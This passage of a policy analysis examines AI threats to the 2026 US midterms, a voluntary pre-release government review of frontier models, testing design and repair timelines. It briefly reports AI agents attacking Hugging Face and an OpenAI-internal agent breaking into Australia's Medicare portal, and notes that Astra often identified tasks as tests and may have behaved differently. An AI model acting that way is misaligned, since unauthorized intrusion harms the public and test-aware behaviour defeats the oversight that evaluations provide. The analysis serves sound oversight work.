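The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's warning about Astra explain the timing more simply. Both had come that summer, so senators would have had reason to discuss AI that September even without an election. Some of them surely also hoped to win votes with the issue, and AP's experts thought the companies had political goals before the midterms too. Blanche also had a stake, as a member of an administration whose party was defending its majorities. But a speaker's motive doesn't show whether a warning is true, and independent tests and published incident reports are better evidence.

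His claim could still have affected the election if an attack had come. If an official had announced in October that hackers had used AI against a voter database, the official would have been giving the kind of warning that the attorney general had already called a political trick.

### What a quiet election proves

The lack of a known attack is weak evidence about whether AI has made elections less safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new models raised the chance of a serious attack on the midterms from 5 percent to 15 percent. The chance of no serious attack would then have fallen only from 95 percent to 85 percent, so one election without an attack is little help in judging whether the models raised the risk.

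Chris Krebs, who led CISA until Trump fired him in 2020, thinks elections are hard to hack. In KJZZ's *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026), he calls the vote as secure as any in the last several years. His main reason is that paper lets people vote and officials count even when machines fail, though more slowly, as happened in Westchester.

Krebs also credits the size of the system, which he puts at 96,000 jurisdictions. That is roughly the number of voting locations; there are far fewer jurisdictions, and many share the same few vendors and state databases. His view is convincing for the vote count but less so for the websites and databases around it, as the Arizona breach shows.

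Wide margins may also have helped. Democrats won the landslide that many polls had predicted, so an attacker had little hope of changing who controlled Congress. Even in the Texas Senate race, an attacker would have had to switch almost 600,000 votes to change the winner. The margins also made false claims of a stolen election less convincing. But they don't explain why nobody caused serious disruption, since an attacker who only wants disruption can cause it as easily in a safe district as in a close one.

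AI companies' restrictions on their models are a weaker explanation for the quiet, because they can account for it only if some attackers were willing and otherwise able to act but lacked a good enough model. No such group is publicly known. The open-weight model Kimi K3 had been free to download for months, and the people who attacked water systems in July relied on exposed devices. Restrictions may have stopped some inexperienced people from trying through an ordinary chatbot account, but the companies haven't published enough to show how many.

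Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have been quietly stopped, while others might come to light much later. The Illinois and Medicare breaches both went unnoticed for weeks. A lack of reported attacks is less reassuring in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because CISA is doing less and trust between it and the states has been damaged. The most likely undetected attack is a theft of voter data, which would not disrupt the election itself. Anyone who changed many votes would also have had to get past the paper audits in states that hold them.

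Krebs believes that foreign attackers found hacking too difficult and turned to propaganda. In early October, a Russian state-backed propaganda campaign called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts to target the American, Israeli and French elections at once. But CNA reports that foreign activity did not surge around Election Day as expected, and that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from each other. If attackers had simply switched from hacking to propaganda, there should have been more propaganda.

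Krebs's other suggestion, that events in France, Poland and Israel had stretched Russia's resources, fits the low level of both activities better. Paper ballots and audits explain well why nobody is known to have altered the count. The lack of wider disruption may mean only that few capable attackers tried very hard in 2026. An attacker with more interest in the next election would find many of the same weaknesses in websites and county networks.

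## Government review before release: the 30-day US scheme

Election offices can often fix or work around a weakness if they learn of it early enough. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, could in principle give them more time by inviting AI developers to let the federal government examine their most capable models before release. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed leaves nearly every decision to the developer.

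### What the order asks of developers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that government agencies set using classified tests. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell how capable a model has to be to qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting the head of CISA and several other officials. Only hacking ability counts, so a model would not qualify for being unusually good at writing false election stories.

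A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. Public release typically comes after this partner phase, according to the law firm Fenwick's guide *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The government may therefore see a model well over a month before the public does, although news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

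It is less clear who examines the model during those 30 days. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the arrangement and to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's AI testing center. OpenAI proposed a different plan in a policy paper the same day. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the company wanted CAISI's civilian scientists to oversee frontier models. That would probably have suited election offices better, since CAISI had published test results and the NSA does most of its work in secret.

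The order sets no consequences for a bad result, and it rules out using this part of it to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could submit a model, learn that it can break into a state government's network, and release it the next day without violating the order.

In practice, a developer might not feel so free. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood it to be about a way around the safeguards. The government used export controls, which don't depend on the June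 order, and did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the new and the earlier safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the earlier safeguards justified a shutdown. A test before release could have shown whether the safeguards were adequate without cutting off customers, some of whom may have been using the models for defense.

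Later in June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes this to one unnamed source and calls it the first such request before a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited rollout was not the company's preferred long-term approach. Neither episode took place under the finished framework, but developers deciding whether to volunteer a model in August would have known about both.

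Two other measures in the order may matter more to election offices. The order gave CISA 30 days to help state and local authorities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury the same deadline to form a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate fixes. The federal government has classed election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, so both measures could cover them. But the order never mentions elections, and its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

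### A framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House previewed the framework that month with selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent.

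Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he calls the review a "productive process" and says it was voluntary but "we of course did it." He gave no dates or findings, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework. CBS News reports that the scheme doesn't require the government or a company to release the results or even disclose that a review took place. A county clerk who read about the review could not tell whether anyone had tried Astra on software like the county's.

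A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government early knowledge of new abilities, including ones that could help its own hacking operations, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. The columnist also thinks there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. Another reason for secrecy is that a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid scrutiny.

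But the head start could harm election offices. An agency that wants to use a newly found flaw against foreign computers has a reason not to tell the manufacturer, which would leave American counties running the same software exposed. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so it would often face this choice. Without published rules, nobody outside the government can tell how it chooses.

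More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The main arguments in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) are that the public should be able to hold the government to account for a process that could restrict access to powerful technology, that rules that only the largest companies have read give them an advantage, and that members of Congress need to know how the existing reviews work before they write a law about them.

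The organizations accept that the government may have to withhold some parts. This greatly narrows the disagreement, because the columnist argues mostly about what the tests reveal, while the letter is mostly about the rules for running them. The June order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the rest of the framework. Officials could publish who does the testing, how long it takes, whom they warn about a flaw and what they do after a bad result, while keeping the test problems and any unfixed flaws secret. The case for publishing that much seems strong, and it would give election offices most of the information they need to know what to expect.

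### What a useful test would include

A review meant to protect elections would need copies of the software that elections use. Testers could build a mock county with a clerk's office network, a pollbook server and a registration website with invented voter records, then test whether the new model can break into it. Federally accredited laboratories already receive voting systems for certification, so they could host some of the testing if the manufacturers agreed. Pollbook vendors and states would have to lend the rest of the software.

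Testers should run the previous model on the same mock county. If it finds eight flaws and the new model finds those eight and three more, the vendors need to hear about all eleven. But only the three additional flaws help much in judging the danger of releasing the new model.

They would also need many attempts. A model that succeeded 26 percent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so ten failures are weak evidence that a county is safe. To rule out a success rate of 1 percent with the same 95 percent confidence, the model would have to fail 299 times in a row.

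Running 299 attempts probably wouldn't be expensive. At $429 each, the cost of a typical successful run by Astra on AISI's hardened network, they would total about $128,000. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Building a realistic county and hiring people who understand elections would cost more than running the model.

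Tests with the safeguards off measure what an attacker could do with a stolen copy or an open-weight model of similar ability, while tests with them on measure what someone with an ordinary account could do. OpenAI's figures for Astra differed greatly between its standard and less restricted versions, so seeing the figure for only one could badly mislead an election official. Testers should also try to get around the safeguards, since the government was apparently concerned that people could do this with Fable 5.

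The findings then have to reach people who can act on them, which for a pollbook means the vendor and every state that uses the product. The vendor can write a fix, but the states have to plan for election day without it. The June order allows confidentiality rules to protect the developer's model, but those rules should not prevent a warning about someone else's software. The new clearinghouse could deliver such warnings, but it is unclear whether it has handled one about an election product.

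Testers should also keep complete records of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result of a test can miss a serious mistake along the way. After a real attack, investigators could use these records to compare the intruder's commands with those the model had used on the mock county, and ask the developer to search its own logs for a match. A resemblance would not prove that the attacker used that model, but it would give investigators evidence that didn't come from the developer.

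Prosecutors also have a reason to want these records, because the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

Published assessments have covered parts of this list. OpenAI tested Astra with different levels of restriction, AISI used simulated company networks, and Irregular used real software. Mojave Research examined real voting equipment, but to find flaws in it rather than to measure a model. It is unknown whether the federal review of Astra combined any of these elements.

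### A repair that takes 95 days

Suppose the government receives a model 30 days before release and finds a flaw in a voting machine on the first day. Assume the manufacturer needs 30 days to write a fix, the certifiers need 45 days to approve it, and counties need 20 days to install it, a total of 95 days. These assumptions are optimistic, since Georgia's new software took about ten months to prepare and another five to certify.

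OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A 30-day government review before that date would have started on 4 August, though the actual date on which the government received Astra is not public. A 95-day repair that started on 4 August would have finished on 7 November, four days after the election. If the manufacturer had heard about the flaw only on the release date, the repair would have finished a month later, on 7 December.

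If the government had got the model on 31 July, the last machine would have been repaired on election day, just meeting the deadline. That would have been too late for anyone who voted early on an unrepaired machine. If early voting started on 13 October, the government would have needed the model by 10 July, three weeks before it finished the framework.

Websites are much easier to fix. A state can repair its own registration portal without federal certification, and a 7-day fix begun on 4 August would have been ready on 11 August, more than three weeks before Astra's release.

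The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Repair | Days needed | Finished, if access begins 4 August | Latest access for a finish by 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machine, as above | 95 | 7 November | 31 July |
| Testers need 10 days to find the flaw | 105 | 17 November | 21 July |
| Certification takes 30 days | 80 | 23 October | 15 August |
| Certification takes 150 days, about as long as for Georgia's software | 200 | 20 February 2027 | 17 April |
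| Registration website | 7 | 11 August | 27 October |

A repair finishes before the election if it takes no longer than the early-access period plus the days from release to the election. For Astra, that was 30 + 61 = 91 days, four fewer than the voting machine repair needed. OpenAI could have allowed enough time by giving access four days earlier or by releasing the model on 30 August after the same 30 days of early access.

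But the length of certification probably matters more than either date. Cutting it from 45 days to 30 would have moved the end of the repair from just after the vote to 11 days before it. A repair that took as long to certify as Georgia's would have been finished more than three months after the vote. A developer could not realistically hand over a finished model that much earlier, because the model might not exist yet.

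An election office that heard about the flaw in August could store its machines more securely, print spare voter lists and plan a larger audit. None of this requires certification, so the warning would be worth sending even if the fix were certain to be late. These measures may also be a better use of the warning than a finished repair, because Ben Adida's objection to changing Georgia's software shortly before an election would apply to a fix that reached counties on 23 October.

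### Models that never reach the reviewers

A voluntary review covers only the models that developers submit. The biggest American companies have reasons to take part, since they want good relations with the government and have seen what it can do with export controls. A small developer that never saw the framework might not know that its model qualifies. Semafor, citing Politico, reported that the reviews would cover only top-tier models from US developers.

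The scheme leaves out Chinese open-weight models. CAISI and AISI did test Kimi K3, but published their results a week after Moonshot AI launched it. A warning at that stage can still help election offices prepare, but it comes too late to delay the release.

Testers may also underestimate a model that they do receive. Thirty days is short, and users keep finding better ways to get results from a model for months after its release. A model that identifies a task as a possible test, as Astra often did, may also behave differently. Finding nothing in August would therefore be weak reassurance about what attackers could do by November. Finding a working attack would be much more informative, because one is enough to justify a repair.

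A bigger problem is that the government gets access only when a release is planned, but a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the 30 days would never have begun. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was also working inside OpenAI. A review before release could not have prevented either attack unless the government had received the models much earlier.

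To cover this risk, a developer would have to give outsiders access to a model before running it on internal networks. The order would allow this, since a developer can ask about a model under development, but it doesn't call for it.

### Reviewers who report to the White House

The federal testers became less independent during the autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

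Five days after the election, PBS News carried an Associated Press story (*AP sources*, 2026) in which two unnamed former officials said the center's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The Associated Press also found that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had asked why the center no longer published its reports on AI systems.

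Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It could use both, since it has only $10 million a year. For most kinds of AI testing, those benefits might justify the closer ties. But when the tests concern elections, officials who answer to the president have a stake in the results and in when the public hears about them, because his party has candidates on the ballot.

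Suppose the testers had learned in mid-October that a new model could break into a voting system used in a closely contested state. The White House could have kept this quiet to avoid discouraging its own voters, or announced it to make a defeat easier to dispute. Officials had already held back the intelligence report on voting machines. The administration could have done plenty of harm just by choosing when to disclose the finding, without falsifying anything.

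There is no evidence that anyone misused a model review in this way in 2026, but people who distrusted the administration had little reason to believe a reassuring result, and nobody could check it because the rules were secret. The testers could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand to send any finding to the manufacturer and to election officials from both parties on the same day. They could also share the work with AISI, whose staff have no party stake in American elections. But AISI might not publish quickly. It released Astra's results on the hardened network four weeks after the vote.

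Since September, the administration has relied more on companies checking themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a risk from internal use that the June order largely doesn't cover.

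An auditor hired by an AI company has a different problem, because the company can limit what outside evaluators see or end the arrangement, as the Associated Press notes. But such an auditor wouldn't answer to a politician, so its findings could be useful alongside a government test, particularly if the two disagreed. The White House does not appear to have published the August framework before the December meeting.

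### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks. He said the model was more likely than earlier ones to help criminals or take unauthorized actions such as hacking, and that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for it. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of the model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

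Anthropic based the decision on its own testing, and Johnson doesn't mention the federal review playing any part. It shows what an assessment can achieve when the people who read the results can also hold back the model. The decision also went further than the June order by restricting the model inside the company as well as outside.

A company can also decide not to wait. Amodei indicated that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it, and he hoped the delay would encourage them to support a wider halt. He favors rules that would block companies from training and deploying new models until they had matching safeguards, and he suggested that Congress could let CAISI decide when a pause was necessary. In an essay on his site, he compares frontier models to airplanes and argues that the law should require technical testing for them too. Such a law would fix the order's main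 weakness, the lack of any consequence. It would also give a great deal of power to CAISI, whose staff now reportedly answer to the White House, so Congress would also have to address their independence.

A similar delay would have helped election offices only in certain ways. If OpenAI had postponed Astra by six weeks, to 15 October, and the government had still received the model on 4 August, the 95-day voting machine repair would have finished on 7 November as before. If the 30-day review had moved with the release, the government would have received Astra on 15 September and the repair would have finished six weeks later, on 19 December.

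Better safeguards avoid this problem because Anthropic or OpenAI can improve a classifier on its own computers. The change protects every county at once from misuse by that company's users, with nothing to certify or install.
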